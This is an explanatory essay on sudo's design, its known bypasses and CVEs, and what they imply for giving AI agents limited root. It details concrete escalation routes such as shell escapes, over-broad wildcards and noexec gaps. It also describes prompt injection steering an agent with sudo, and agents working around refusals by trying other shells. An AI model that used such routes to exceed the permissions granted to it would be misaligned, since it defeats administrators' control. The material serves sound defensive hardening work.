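# What the history of sudo privilege escalation implies for giving AI agents limited root

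## Root, sudo and AI agents as administrators

Sudo is a program for Unix and related operating systems, such as Linux and macOS. It lets an administrator give a user some of the powers of root, the account that controls the whole machine. A written policy lists which commands each user may run, and sudo runs only those. Since the 1990s, administrators have used it to divide work, so that one person may restart a service and another may clear the print queue without either knowing the root password.

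AI agents now do some system administration. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and act on the results. Many administrative tasks, such as installing a package, need root, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide how much power to give it. "Limited root" is meant to allow some tasks as root and prevent the rest. Administrators have tried this with human users for decades, and the manuals and security advisories record many of the ways it went wrong.

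### Root and set-user-ID programs

Unix gives every user a number, the user ID, and marks every file with its owner's ID. Ritchie and Thompson, who created Unix, described nine permission bits for each file in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System*, a revised version of their 1974 paper. The bits separately permit reading, writing and execution by the owner, the owner's group and everyone else. User ID 0 is exempt from these restrictions. Ritchie and Thompson called its holder the super-user, and the account is usually named root. On traditional Unix systems, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, a process (a running program) with an effective user ID of 0 bypasses every permission check in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

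The practical reason for a super-user account is that some jobs involve everybody's files. Ritchie and Thompson's example was a backup program, which copies the whole file system and later reloads it, and so has to read and write files regardless of who owns them. A single exemption is also simple to build, since the kernel only has to check whether the user ID is zero. The drawback is that the traditional kernel has no level between an ordinary user and an all-powerful one. In *On the Security of UNIX*, Ritchie (1977) wrote that the super-user could read any file, write any file other than a directory, change any file's owner and protection, and make privileged requests to the kernel. He called the notion of a super-user "a theoretical, and usually practical, blemish" on any protection scheme.

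Ordinary users still sometimes need root's power. In early Unix, only the super-user could ask the kernel for a new directory, yet everyone needed directories. Unix solved this with a tenth bit on each file, the set-user-ID bit. When someone runs a program with this bit set, the process takes the user ID of the file's owner while the program runs. The super-user owned the command for making directories, and the command had this bit set, so anyone could run it with the super-user's power. The command checked that the caller had the right to create the directory before creating it.

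Such a process has two user IDs. According to *credentials(7)*, another Linux manual page, the real user ID determines who owns the process and the effective user ID determines what the process may do. A set-user-ID program that belongs to root therefore runs with root's effective ID and the caller's real ID, so it can look up who called it. The kernel no longer checks what the process may do, so the program's own code has to protect the machine. Ritchie warned in 1977 about set-user-ID programs "not sufficiently careful of what is fed into them".

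Sudo is itself a set-user-ID program. According to its manual page, *sudo(8)*, it works only if root owns its file and the set-user-ID bit is on. Unlike the directory command, which did one thing as root, sudo can do anything as root that its policy allows.

### What sudo replaced

The older tool was su, which starts a session as another user, root by default, and requires that user's password. Anyone who needed root for a single command had to know the root password, which gave them unrestricted access. Everything Sysadmin's *Remembering Evi Nemeth* (2013) recounts that this worked well enough while a department had one or two big computers and a few trusted administrators. Then workstations arrived, hundreds of them in one organisation, typically all with the same root password. Telling the owner of one workstation the password therefore gave that person root on the others too.

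The workarounds were poor. Separate passwords for each machine left administrators with hundreds to memorise or write down. Rutgers had a command called "slide" that let chosen accounts become root without a password, so anyone who found one of those accounts logged in and unattended could become root too. At one site with 120 workstations, only root could eject a CD-ROM, and users asked for this so often that an administrator spent a week writing a special command for it.

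Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote sudo around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to sudo's history file. An updated version went out on the Usenet discussion network in December 1985, and a group at the University of Colorado Boulder kept improving it. In 1991 Dave Hieb and Jeff Nieusma wrote a version with a richer policy format for a consulting firm. Todd Miller released the Boulder version in 1994 and still maintains sudo. Everything Sysadmin gives much of the credit for sudo's spread to Evi Nemeth, who put it in her handbook for system administrators and taught it at conferences.

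With sudo, users type their own passwords, and the root password stays with the few people who already had it. The policy can allow one user to run a single command and another to run any command. To withdraw a permission, an administrator deletes a line from the policy, whereas su would have required changing the root password on every machine.

### One rule and one request

Sudo's policy normally sits in a file called `/etc/sudoers`. Each rule in it follows the pattern "who where = (as_whom) what", as Debian's *sudoers(5)*, the manual for the policy format, puts it. One of the manual's examples reads:

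`dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm`

The "who" is a user named dgb, and the "where" is a machine named boulder. Naming the machine lets a site keep one policy file for all its computers; this line gives dgb no permissions on any other machine. The name in parentheses, operator, is the account the commands run under. Without the parentheses, they would run as root. The "what" is a list of three programs, which list files, stop processes and remove print jobs.

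Small changes to such a line can greatly change what it permits. In a variant from the same manual, `(root)` comes before `/bin/kill`, so dgb still lists files as operator but stops processes as root. Dgb also removes print jobs as root, because the setting carries over to the commands after it. The rule names no arguments, the words that follow a command and tell it what to act on. Sudo therefore lets dgb supply any arguments, which means dgb can stop any process on the machine. When several rules match a request, the last one applies, even if an earlier one is more specific. `ALL` can fill any of the four places, and a rule that allows `ALL` commands as root grants full root.

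Suppose the user dgb, on the machine boulder, types `sudo -u operator /bin/ls`. The kernel starts sudo with root's effective user ID, and sudo uses the real user ID to identify dgb. It then searches the policy for a rule that matches the user, machine, target account and command. If the policy does not list a user at all, sudo sends mail about the attempt, by default to root. Next, dgb must enter a password, though root and anyone whose rule carries the `NOPASSWD` tag are exempt. Sudo caches a successful authentication, normally for that terminal only. The default duration is five minutes according to *sudo(8)* and fifteen according to Debian's manual.

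Every program inherits named settings, called environment variables, from whatever started it, and some of them change how the program behaves. By default, sudo then discards most of dgb's variables and builds a minimal set for the command. It records the request in the system log, where it also records refusals. Finally, it creates a new process, sets the user and group IDs to operator's, and starts `/bin/ls`.

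Sudo does all of this checking before the command starts. After that, according to the manual, the program "is free to do whatever it pleases, including run other programs". By default, a process that sudo starts as root is as powerful as any other root process. Optional sudo features can block or check the further commands it runs, but those features have limits. Most of the trouble with limited root arises because a sudoers rule determines which program starts as root but gives much less control over what that program does next.

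### Least privilege, escalation and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege is older than sudo. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among design principles that security textbooks still repeat. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* restates it as a rule that every program and user should operate with as few privileges as possible, and gives sudo as an application. Under this principle, a person whose job is to clear the print queue gets only the command that removes print jobs.

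Privilege escalation occurs when someone gains more power on a system than an administrator granted, a failure that least privilege is supposed to contain. For example, a user who is allowed only to view one log file as root has escalated if they end up with an unrestricted root session. A permission that allows this is root-equivalent, however narrow it looks in the policy file.

Sometimes a person benefits from a privilege they don't hold. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users ran a shared compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not access. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused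 Deputy*, a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

The compiler held authority from two sources, its own and the user's. It used its own on the user's behalf and had no way to detect this, although no check had malfunctioned. The same can happen with any set-user-ID program, or any program that sudo starts as root at someone else's request.

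### How an agent comes to hold an account

A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself. In an agent, the surrounding software extracts a proposed command from the model's output, runs it as a process, and returns the result as text, which the model uses to propose the next command. The process inherits its user ID from that software, which got it from the person or service that launched it. The kernel has no record that a model proposed the command.

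An agent that a developer launches from a terminal usually runs under the developer's own account, with access to the developer's files and whatever sudo rules apply to the developer. The alternative is to give the agent a separate account. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". Accountability is a good argument for a separate account, because sudo's log attributes the agent's commands to the developer when they share one.

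An agent may need sudo for ordinary work, such as installing a database server. The install command fails because the agent's account cannot write to system directories, and the standard remedy, which appears throughout the public documentation that models learn from, is to repeat the command with `sudo` in front. Sudo normally reads the password from a terminal, and according to *sudo(8)* it stops with an error if there is none, which is common for software running unattended. A person can type the password when it is needed. An administrator can also waive the password, for every command or for a short list, or run the whole agent as root, which makes sudo unnecessary. Inside some containers (isolated environments that share the host's kernel), sudo cannot become root because a Linux flag called "no new privileges" makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID bits.

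The most tempting way to give an agent limited root is to let it run a short list of commands through sudo without a password. The agent can then keep working unattended, and the arrangement seems safe in theory.

Agents also read text that their users did not write, including web pages, error messages and other people's code. Prompt injection is text that an outsider places where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. It can work because the model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. For example, an agent allowed to restart a web server as root might read a log in which a visitor has planted an instruction to restart it. If the agent complies, sudo identifies the correct account, finds a valid rule and writes an accurate log entry, but it does not check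 whether the command originated with the user or the visitor. Hardy's compiler was in the same position, but it could misuse its authority only through a file name, whereas an agent takes instructions on any subject.

People fall for planted text too, and an agent may also push at a limit with no outsider involved, simply because the limit stands between it and its task; how often agents really do so is an empirical matter. In each of these cases the damage depends on how far the permission actually reaches. A partial grant of root can turn out wider than its author intended in four ways:

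1. The permitted program does too much. An administrator allows a text editor so that a user can change one file, and the editor has a shell escape, a feature for starting other commands from inside it. Those commands run as root as well.
2. The rule matches too much. A wildcard, a character such as `*` that stands for any text, can let through commands that the author of the rule never had in mind.
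3. The caller's settings leak in. The program and the rule may both be sound, but an environment variable survives sudo's cleaning and changes what the program does as root.
4. Sudo itself has a flaw. Careful rules are no defence against a mistake in the code that enforces them, such as Baron Samedit, a memory error that researchers disclosed in 2021, and administrators depend on sudo's developers for the repair.

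## Commands that hand over full root

A permission is root-equivalent if its holder can run any command as root using only what the permission allows and what an ordinary account can already do. This can happen even when every program involved works as documented. A user has also obtained root if they change a file today that will cause a program running as root to execute their commands tomorrow.

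Many permissions are dangerous without being root-equivalent. In one example from the sudo manual, an operator may stop processes, shut the machine down and restart it. An operator who misuses those commands can interrupt everyone's work and lose data, but cannot read a colleague's files or rewrite sudo's policy. An administrator can list the worst outcomes of such a permission and decide whether it is worth granting. They cannot make that list for a root-equivalent permission, because its holder can also delete the logs and grant themselves more permissions. Permission to read any file as root is a borderline case. It exposes every secret on the machine, and it becomes root-equivalent if one of those secrets is enough to log in as root.

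### Why naming the program is not enough

Sudo normally stops checking once a program starts, however strictly a rule identifies that program. A sudoers rule can include a digest, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that sudo refuses to run the file if anyone has altered it. The digest doesn't limit what the program can do once it is running, so an editor that passes the check still has all its functions.

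Digests address a different problem, which is that users may be able to modify the programs they are allowed to run as root. In the manual's example, the operator may run a backup script as root, and the script is in a directory that the operator can write to. Without a digest, the operator could replace the script with any other program and gain full root. The same is true of any permitted program that its user can modify, however harmless the original was. An AI agent could easily end up with such a permission, because agents routinely write scripts and an administrator may approve one without moving it. A digest does not fully solve the problem, because according to the manual, a user who can write to the file may be able to swap it after the check and before the program starts. It is safer to keep the script where the agent's account cannot change it.

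Most other root-equivalent permissions involve a program that can start other programs, run code its user supplies, or write to any file.

Shell escapes, the classic way for one program to start another, let someone working in a text editor run a command, such as listing a directory, without closing the document. Pagers, which display long text one screen at a time, often have the same feature. This is harmless under an ordinary account because the new command gains no extra powers, but if sudo started the editor as root, the new command runs as root too. The sudo manual's list of common programs with shell escapes also includes mail programs, terminal programs and shells themselves. Commands run through a shell escape bypass sudo's policy, and by default they also bypass its log, which records only that the editor started.

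A user who can run an interpreter as root with code of their choice can do anything root can, without needing a shell escape. The same is true of many programs that people do not think of as interpreters, because they accept scripts, plug-ins or configuration files that name commands to run.

The ability to write files is easier to overlook. Unix keeps its accounts, scheduled jobs and sudo policy in files. If a user can choose what a program running as root writes and where, the user can change any of these without starting another program. Tools that copy files, unpack archives or restore backups can all allow this. The manual describes its operator example as "commands limited to simple maintenance", but the list includes tools for restoring backups and doesn't restrict their arguments, so even that rule may grant more access than it appears to.

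Public catalogues list ordinary Unix programs with these abilities, and both auditors and attackers consult them. An administrator can check a policy against one, but a program's absence from it is weak evidence that the program is safe. Nobody has examined every program with every option, and the catalogues don't cover a site's own scripts.

### Four tasks near the boundary

Permission to restart a single service is often the ideal partial permission, because the rule can fix both the command and the service's name, and the worst direct result is an interruption. But a restarted service rereads its configuration and reruns its program file. If the service runs as root and the agent can edit either of those, the agent decides what root runs. This arrangement is realistic, because a developer may well want an agent to change a web application and then restart it. If the service runs under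 its own account, as many web servers mostly do, controlling its code gives the agent only that account's powers.

Installing packages is the hardest of these tasks to allow without giving full root. A package can contain scripts, which the installer runs as root because some software needs system changes during setup. A database server, for example, may need its own user account, data directories and an entry in the list of services to start. A package can also extend sudo's policy. According to the manual, an administrator can create a directory, `/etc/sudoers.d`, where the package manager can place sudoers rules during installation. So anyone who can install a package they made has full root, even when every component works as intended.

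An administrator could instead permit only certain named packages from the operating system's own repository. The repository's maintainers then decide what runs as root, and the permission can be less than full root, provided the agent cannot change where the installer looks for packages or pass it other options. But someone has to write the list in advance, and an agent building unfamiliar software often learns which library is missing only when the build fails. Allowing every package in the repository would avoid the interruptions, but it would let the agent choose among a huge number of programs and install scripts whose maintainers did not assume that the person choosing might be untrustworthy. I see no sudoers rule for installing packages that is both convenient and clearly less than full root.

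In the most common setup, permission to manage containers is equivalent to root, because the container manager runs as root and the caller can choose which host directories a container may see and change. A caller who can share any directory can change any file on the host. Some container managers can run entirely under the caller's own account, and these need no sudo rule. A rule that only allows restarting one existing container is much like a rule that allows restarting a service, and the same conditions apply.

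Permission to edit one configuration file can give a user full root through either the editor or the file. If the editor runs as root, the grant is root-equivalent whatever the file contains, because of shell escapes and because most editors can open other files. If the editor does not run as root, the risk depends on which programs read the file. One of the manual's rules lets a user edit the login message, where little can go wrong, and the file that matches machine names to network addresses. A bad entry in the second file could send the machine's traffic to the wrong place, which is dangerous but does not by itself run a command as root. Permission to edit a file that determines which programs root starts, however, is root-equivalent.

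### Noexec and the ways to start a program

Sudo's manual lists four approaches to shell escapes: restrict, intercept, log and noexec. Restricting means not permitting programs that can run arbitrary commands, or permitting an editor only in a special mode that disables its shell escapes. But so many programs have shell escapes that limiting users to programs without them is, according to the manual, "often unworkable".

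Noexec lets the program run and tries to stop it from starting any other. The manual's example is:

`aaron shanty = NOEXEC: /usr/bin/more, /usr/bin/vi`

Sudo's noexec feature is meant to let a user run a pager or an editor as root without being able to open a root shell from inside it. *Sudo version 1.6.8 now available* (Miller, 2004) introduced the feature. Most programs are dynamically linked, meaning that they load standard functions from shared library files when they start. Sudo made these programs load an extra library first, in which the functions for starting another program always returned an error. Noexec had no effect on statically linked programs, as Miller acknowledged, because they carry their own copies of the standard functions.

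The method also required sudo's developers to know every function that could start a program, and they missed some. The security flaw publicly recorded as CVE-2016-7032 involved two functions that start a shell. According to Sudo's advisory, noexec replaced the lower-level functions that these two depend on, but on Linux the standard C library used private names for its internal calls and so bypassed the replacements. The shell itself used the replaced functions, so it could not start other programs, but it could still run its built-in commands and write their output to files. A malicious user might therefore have modified system files, possibly including the sudoers file.

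Sudo's advisory on CVE-2016-7076 describes another function that noexec failed to block, which expands abbreviations in text and can run commands in the process. Both flaws dated from version 1.6.8, the first with noexec. The fix for the second came out on October 11, 2016 (Miller, 2016, *sudo 1.8.18p1 released*), so that flaw had lasted twelve years. Florian Weimer reported both. The manual now lists sixteen functions that noexec can block.

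Neither flaw mattered to sites that did not use noexec, and how serious they were for sites that did is debatable. Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-7032* (2017) lists a high severity score of 7.0 but a priority of "negligible". Explaining the low priority, Seth Arnold of Ubuntu's security team wrote that noexec "seems doomed to failure in the general case", because a program can make requests to the kernel directly, use something other than the standard C library, or have a memory flaw that a user exploits. Arnold recommended blocking the requests in the kernel instead, or using a system such as AppArmor, which lets an administrator restrict the files and programs available to each process.

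On Linux systems that support it, sudo's 2016 repair had already added a seccomp filter, which makes the kernel block requests to start a program no matter which library function they came from. The kernel is a much better place for the check because many library functions can start another program, but only a few system calls (requests to the kernel) can. The list of blocked system calls still needs care. Sudo-rs, a newer version of sudo in the programming language Rust, gained a seccomp-based noexec feature on July 1, 2025, which its developers expected to work on statically linked programs too. The changelog of sudo-rs (2026) records a repair on August 4, 2025, because noexec could not prevent every shell escape on systems that run programs for more than one processor architecture.

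Even if noexec blocked every attempt to start another program, the permitted program would still run as root. According to the sudo-rs manual, noexec does not protect against malicious programs, which can load new code into their own memory without starting another program, and it does not stop a program from overwriting files. It is useful against a pager that lets users open a shell, but much less so against a program whose behaviour the user can control in other ways.

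### Checking each further command

Noexec also blocks legitimate uses. An editor may need to run a spelling checker, and a maintenance script may consist mostly of calls to other programs. Sudo 1.9.8, released in 2021, added intercept, which checks each command that a permitted program tries to start against the sudoers rules and allows or refuses it. In the manual's example, the user chuck may run any command on one machine in intercept mode, and sudo checks and logs any other commands that it starts.

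Intercept can work in two ways. The first uses an extra library, as the original noexec did, but the replacement functions get a decision from sudo instead of always failing. Like the original noexec, this method doesn't cover statically linked programs. The second, called trace, is available on Linux and uses the kernel's debugging facilities to pause a process when it tries to start a program. Trace covers statically linked programs but prevents debuggers from working, because they need the same facilities.

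Neither sudo's trace mode nor its library method can intercept commands built into a shell, or restrict which sensitive files a shell reads and writes. This is a large gap when the shell runs as root, since changing one file may be enough to gain full root. A program might also change a command in the short time after sudo approves it and before it starts. Since version 1.9.12, trace mode has compared the command with the approved one before letting it run, but the library method has no such check.

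VulnCheck's *Sudo through 1.9.17p2 Intercept Policy Bypass via execveat* (2026) records that trace mode also had a gap, because sudo did not apply the policy to `execveat`, a system call for starting programs. A user with permission for certain commands could run programs that the policy denied, and sudo would not log them. The manual already listed `execveat` as a call that intercept did not cover. Debian's *CVE-2026-82474* marks its sudo packages as vulnerable but describes the security impact as negligible. That rating is defensible for an optional feature with a documented limitation, but an administrator who had relied on intercept to confine an agent could reasonably disagree.

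Intercept can disrupt legitimate work even when it functions correctly. In a trial described on the project's blog (Sudo, 2021), a standard tool for editing the list of accounts stopped working as soon as intercept was on, before the tester had forbidden anything. When the tester denied access to shells, the editor vi could no longer list files, because it runs its commands through a shell. Agents commonly do the same, so a rule that denies shells may block most of their work along with the escapes.

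Sudo-rs, the default sudo in Ubuntu 25.10, does not support intercept. Debian 13 packages an earlier version of sudo-rs that also lacks noexec and sudoedit. An administrator therefore has to know which sudo a machine runs before relying on any of these protections.

The remaining approach, logging, records further commands without stopping them. It uses the same mechanisms as intercept and misses the same things.

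### Sudoedit

Sudoedit never runs the editor as root, so a shell escape from the editor gives the user no extra privileges. Miller introduced it in 2004 alongside noexec. The manual's example, `operator ALL = sudoedit /etc/motd`, lets the operator edit the login message on any machine. Sudo makes a temporary copy of the file, opens the copy in an editor running with the operator's own permissions, and updates the original from the copy when the operator has finished. The operator can also use any editor, with its usual settings.

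An agent does not need an interactive editor, but the division of work suits it well. The complicated program, whether an editor or the agent's own software, handles an ordinary file, and root only does the copying. Privileged helpers, small programs that perform a fixed set of operations as root, apply the same idea to other tasks.

Even copying a file safely took several attempts. Less than a month after sudoedit appeared, *Sudo version 1.6.8p1 now available* (Miller, 2004) announced a fix for a flaw that could let a malicious user read files without permission. A longer-lasting problem was that users who could write to the directory holding the permitted file could replace it with a link to another file, which sudoedit might then edit as root. Version 1.8.15 added a check on such directories, but it had a race condition, so a change at the right moment could defeat it. Version 1.8.16 added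 a further check for links. Sudoedit now refuses by default to edit files in directories that the user can write to, and sudo-rs does not allow administrators to turn this protection off.

Sudoedit does not check what the user writes. If the permitted file controls what root runs, permission to edit it is equivalent to full root, no matter how safely sudoedit copies the file.

### When a narrow permission stays narrow

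Some sudo rules do remain partial. A rule can require exact arguments, or forbid arguments altogether, and a small program with no freedom left in its arguments may have nothing to offer an attacker. The manual has a good example, which lets any user mount or unmount a CD-ROM on certain machines:

`ALL CDROM = NOPASSWD: /sbin/umount /CDROM, /sbin/mount -o nosuid\,nodev /dev/cd0a /CDROM`

Mounting a disc makes its files available on the system. The rule fixes the device and the directory, so users cannot mount something else or put the disc somewhere harmful. It also requires the `nosuid` option, which makes the kernel ignore set-user-ID bits on the disc, and `nodev`, which makes it ignore files that would give direct access to hardware. Without `nosuid`, a program on a disc from elsewhere could run as root. Whoever wrote the rule had to know this, because the rule would have looked just as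 narrow without that option.

A narrow permission stays narrow when the fixed command cannot start programs or run code that the user supplies, and when the user cannot change the program or any file that controls its behavior. Nothing the program writes can be allowed to affect what root does later, and the settings it inherits must be harmless. An administrator can often confirm this for a program that unmounts a disc, but a large program with plug-ins and many configuration files takes careful study. Whether the permission is safe also depends on the rest of the machine, including the account's other permissions, and can change when an update adds a feature or a colleague makes a directory writable.

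This favours agents with a small, predictable job. An agent that restarts one web server when it stops responding can work with a single fixed command, so long as the agent cannot alter what that server runs as root. An agent that has to diagnose and fix a slow machine may need to run a debugger, install a package or edit a configuration file that the administrator didn't foresee. A list of permitted commands long enough to be useful for such work will probably include one that is equivalent to full root.

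## How sudo rules match commands, and where they match too much

Whether a permission stays narrow also depends on how sudo matches requests to rules, because sudo accepts any request that fits a rule's text.

### Path, arguments and order

Sudo checks the program first. A rule normally gives the program's full path, such as `/bin/ls`, but a user may type a path relative to the current directory, so comparing the two as text would not work. According to Sudo's advisory on a 2005 flaw, sudo looks for rules whose program has the same file name as the one typed, then compares inode and device numbers, which together identify a single file. A rule can also cover many programs. A path that ends in a slash permits every program in that directory, but not in its subdirectories. A wildcard in the path does not match slashes, so `/usr/bin/*` covers `/usr/bin/who` but not `/usr/bin/X11/xterm`.

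Sudo then compares the arguments as a separate string from the command, as Miller (2023) explained in *A question on the same formatted glob, working differently between users*. If the rule contains no arguments, the user may supply any. If it contains only `""`, the user may supply none. Any other text has to match what the user typed. The shortest form of a rule is therefore the most permissive. Miller was answering someone who had put a space and a `*` after the name of a script and found that sudo also ran the script with no arguments, which happens because `*` can match an empty string.

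Sudo applies the last matching rule, so the order of the rules matters. Suppose an agent may restart one service without a password, and a later rule lets everyone in the agent's group run any command with a password. A request to restart the service matches both rules, so sudo asks for a password and the unattended agent gets stuck. The narrow rule also doesn't limit the broad one, so if the agent ever obtains the account's password, it can run anything as root.

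Administrators can spread rules over several files, which sudo reads in alphabetical order. The sudo-rs manual warns that a file named `1_whoops` loads after one named `10_second`, so a badly chosen file name can change which rule applies.

### A wildcard that lets in a second file

Suppose the operators of a system need to read its log. The current log is a file called `/var/log/messages`, and older entries are in files with similar names, such as `messages.1`. Debian's manual has an example that uses a wildcard to cover them all:

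`%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*`

The percent sign marks a group of users, and `cat` prints the contents of files. The rule works as intended for `messages.1`. But `cat` accepts several file names, and sudo joins all the arguments into one string before comparing them with the rule. The `*` matches any characters, including the spaces between arguments, so an operator can name the log and then any other file on the machine. In the manual's example, the second file is `/etc/shadow`, which stores the users' hashed passwords, and the manual notes that this is "probably not what was intended".

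So a rule that appears to cover a few logs lets its user read every file as root. An agent could use this access by accident. While diagnosing a failure, it may well request the log and a configuration file in the same command. Sudo would allow the request, and any passwords in the configuration file would become part of the model's input.

Users noticed the problem early. Mumpower (2000), in *enforcing argument restrictions in sudoers?*, described it on sudo's mailing list and found it hard to believe that nobody had solved it inside sudo in almost ten years. In 2004 another user needed to let someone delete files in certain directories, but saw that the wildcard rule would let that person delete everything. Spangler (2004), in *escaping *, in sudoers*, suggested permitting a script that checks the request instead of permitting the delete command itself. The manual had no note on wildcards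 that match several words until August 2012, when *sudo changeset 8309:fcb9fbac14e0* (Miller, 2012) added one.

Even with the note, users can easily misjudge this behaviour. According to *Entries in sudoers files that include * do not behave like shell globs*, a Launchpad bug report about the same log-reading rule, "Most users do not expect this". In *Sudo and its alternatives*, on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter mchouque (2024) blamed people who mistake wildcards for a more precise kind of pattern, and reported having become root many times as a result. That is one person's experience, but it fits the other complaints.

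### Regular expressions and what they cost

The more precise kind of pattern is the regular expression, a notation that can specify which characters may appear and how many. The manual rewrites the log-reading rule like this:

`%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$`

The first `^` and the final `$` mark the beginning and end of the pattern. Between them, `[^[:space:]]*` matches any number of characters other than white space. Since the arguments can no longer contain a space, the operator can name only one file.

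This became possible more than 21 years after Mumpower's message, when *sudo changeset 13792:bef0b1a14771* (Miller, 2022) added regular expressions for commands and arguments in sudo 1.9.10. In *sudoers regex*, ed-sudo (2019) had already offered a patch for this because of "the risks of inadvertent argument inclusion", and another subscriber replied that the project had rejected a similar patch years earlier.

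However, regular expressions are hard to read. The post on Sudo's blog introducing the feature is by an administrator who dislikes them because it is easy to write one that you cannot understand the next day. The post's rule for reading logs allows only letters and digits after the directory name. This blocks a second file, but it also blocks `messages.1`, which the manual's rule was meant to allow.

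Mistakes can also be hard to find. In Stack Exchange's *sudo sudoers on macos regex not working but wildcards globs are*, a user had put a regular expression in the middle of ordinary arguments. Sudo's syntax checker accepted the file, but the rule never matched, apparently because a regular expression has to cover the whole argument string. This failure was safe because sudo refused the command. However, the user's two wildcard versions did work, and someone in a hurry would probably keep one of those.

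Some rules really do need the precision. In another of the manual's examples, pete may change anyone's password except root's on a certain group of machines:

`pete HPPA = /usr/bin/passwd [A-Za-z]*, !/usr/bin/passwd *root*`

The `!` excludes whatever follows it. The first half of the rule is meant to match a user name, but it matches a letter followed by anything. On systems where the password program accepts options after the name, pete can also make someone's password expire, which, according to the manual, "may not be desirable". The Sudo post tests a similar rule that excludes only the exact argument `root`. Adding an option after the name got past the exclusion and made it possible to lock and unlock root's password.

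The manual's version with a regular expression closes this gap:

`john ALL = /usr/bin/passwd ^[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$, !/usr/bin/passwd root`

John can supply only a single name made of letters, digits and underscores, so he can't add an option. According to the manual, no wildcard rule can express this safely. Even with precise matching, the permission is broad, because John can still set the password of every other account. If one of those accounts belongs to an administrator with full sudo rights, the permission is equivalent to root.

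For anything complicated, the manual recommends checking the arguments in a script instead of in the sudoers file. Sudo-rs more or less forces administrators to do this. It reports an error for regular expressions, and it originally refused every wildcard in arguments in order to "prevent a common configuration mistake". This broke some existing policies. On the Xymon mailing list, for example, a user of Ubuntu 26.04 found that sudo rejected a rule for checking the state of disks. One reply suggested putting the complete command in a script and permitting only that script.

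Many administrative programs take a subcommand, such as "restart", followed by further arguments. According to a request in Launchpad's *Merge from upstream "Add error messages on wildcards and accept a 'final'* (2026), the ban on wildcards created a security risk of its own, because administrators would have to allow far more variants of such commands than they needed. Version 0.2.13 of sudo-rs, from March 2026, therefore accepts a lone `*` as the last argument, meaning "zero or more following arguments". Ubuntu adopted that version the same month. This is a reasonable compromise, because the administrator can fix the subcommand and anyone who reads the rule can see that any arguments may follow it. Sudo-rs still cannot restrict those arguments, so the rule is only as safe as the subcommand's most dangerous option.

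### Why subtracting commands fails

It is tempting to give an agent everything except the commands that seem dangerous. The agent rarely runs into a refusal, and the administrator doesn't have to predict what it will need. Sudo accepts such rules, and the manual includes one as a warning:

`bill ALL = ALL, !SU, !SHELLS`

`SU` and `SHELLS` are aliases, names for lists of commands defined elsewhere in the file. Bill may run any command as root except su and the listed shells. According to the manual, this does not really stop him from running them. He can copy a shell to a file with a different name, which the rule does not exclude, or open one from inside an editor. He could also write a program that starts a root shell. The manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best (and reinforced by policy)".

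The exclusion applies to particular files, but the administrator wants to prevent an unrestricted root session, which can be started in many other ways. Even the manual's list of six shells omits bash, one of the most widely used. Adding bash would not help much, because an interpreter, an editor or a program that does not exist yet could also start a root session. An allowlist can be incomplete too, but users will report the gap when sudo refuses a command they need. They have no such reason to report a gap in a denylist, so it can go unnoticed. Command filters in coding agents have the same problem.

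"Reinforced by policy" refers to rules for people. An employer can tell bill not to open a root shell and discipline him if he does. The exclusion then serves as a reminder and keeps him from opening one absent-mindedly. An agent might treat the same refusal as an error to work around and try another shell as an ordinary troubleshooting step, without any intention to escape.

Limiting the rule to one directory does not solve the problem. In another example from the manual, jill may run everything in `/usr/bin/` except su and the shells, with noexec applied to the pagers. On most systems that directory also contains editors and interpreters, any of which could give her full root.

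Some security standards forbid exclusions altogether. ATO Pathways' hardening rule *Don't define allowed commands in sudoers by means of exclusion* describes them as trivial to bypass. The rule has no automatic fix, because deleting the exclusions would not make a policy safer. The administrator has to work out again which commands the user needs.

This is a little too strict. John's password rule uses `!` sensibly, because the first half of the rule already limits him to one program and one plain name, and the exclusion removes a single value, `root`, from that small set. The regular expression also prevents john from adding anything to the name. Exclusions become unreliable when the set is open-ended, or when a user can write the same request in several ways. For instance, sudo's `fast_glob` option speeds up wildcard matching in paths by comparing only text, which lets a user avoid an excluded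 path by typing a relative one. Regular expressions for command names have the same weakness, and the manual strongly discourages combining them with `!`.

### Between the check and the start

Sudo checks a command and then has the kernel start it. If the user can change the command's file between these steps, sudo may approve one program and start another. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

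Most sudo rules are safe from it because they name programs in system directories, which only root can modify. A rule that permits a script in an agent's own project directory is vulnerable because the agent can change the script.

File digests, supported since sudo 1.8.7, do not close this gap by themselves. Sudo 1.8.20 added a setting called `fdexec` that helps. With it, sudo opens the file once, checks it, and has the kernel run that open file, so replacing the file under the same name has no effect. By default, sudo does this only for commands with a digest, and only if the operating system supports it.

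The setting may not help against a user who can write to the file. Every legitimate update to a program also changes its digest, and sudo then won't run the program until someone corrects the rule. This is tolerable for a backup script that changes once a year, but it would be a nuisance for programs that receive frequent security updates, and an administrator who tires of correcting the rules may remove the digests.

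### When sudo misread a correct rule

In the cases so far, sudo followed the rule as the manual describes, and an administrator could fix the problem by writing a better rule. In other cases, sudo misapplied a correct rule.

The 2005 flaw, CVE-2005-1993, was a race condition that sudo's design should have prevented. Sudo normally ran the program at the path in the rule, not the path the user had typed. But if a rule granting `ALL` commands came later in the file, sudo replaced the stored path with the user's, even when the later rule was for somebody else. A user who was allowed to run a single command and could create symbolic links (files that point to other files) might then run any command. An auditor who read only that user's rule would have found nothing wrong. The flaw affected versions 1.3.1 to 1.6.8p8. Until they could update, administrators could protect themselves by moving all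 the `ALL` rules to the top of the file.

A later bug, described in sudo's advisory *Negation within a Cmnd_Alias not honored*, cancelled exclusions inside command aliases because versions 1.7.0 to 1.7.2p1 applied the `!` twice. In the advisory's example, a user meant to be able to change every password except root's could also change root's.

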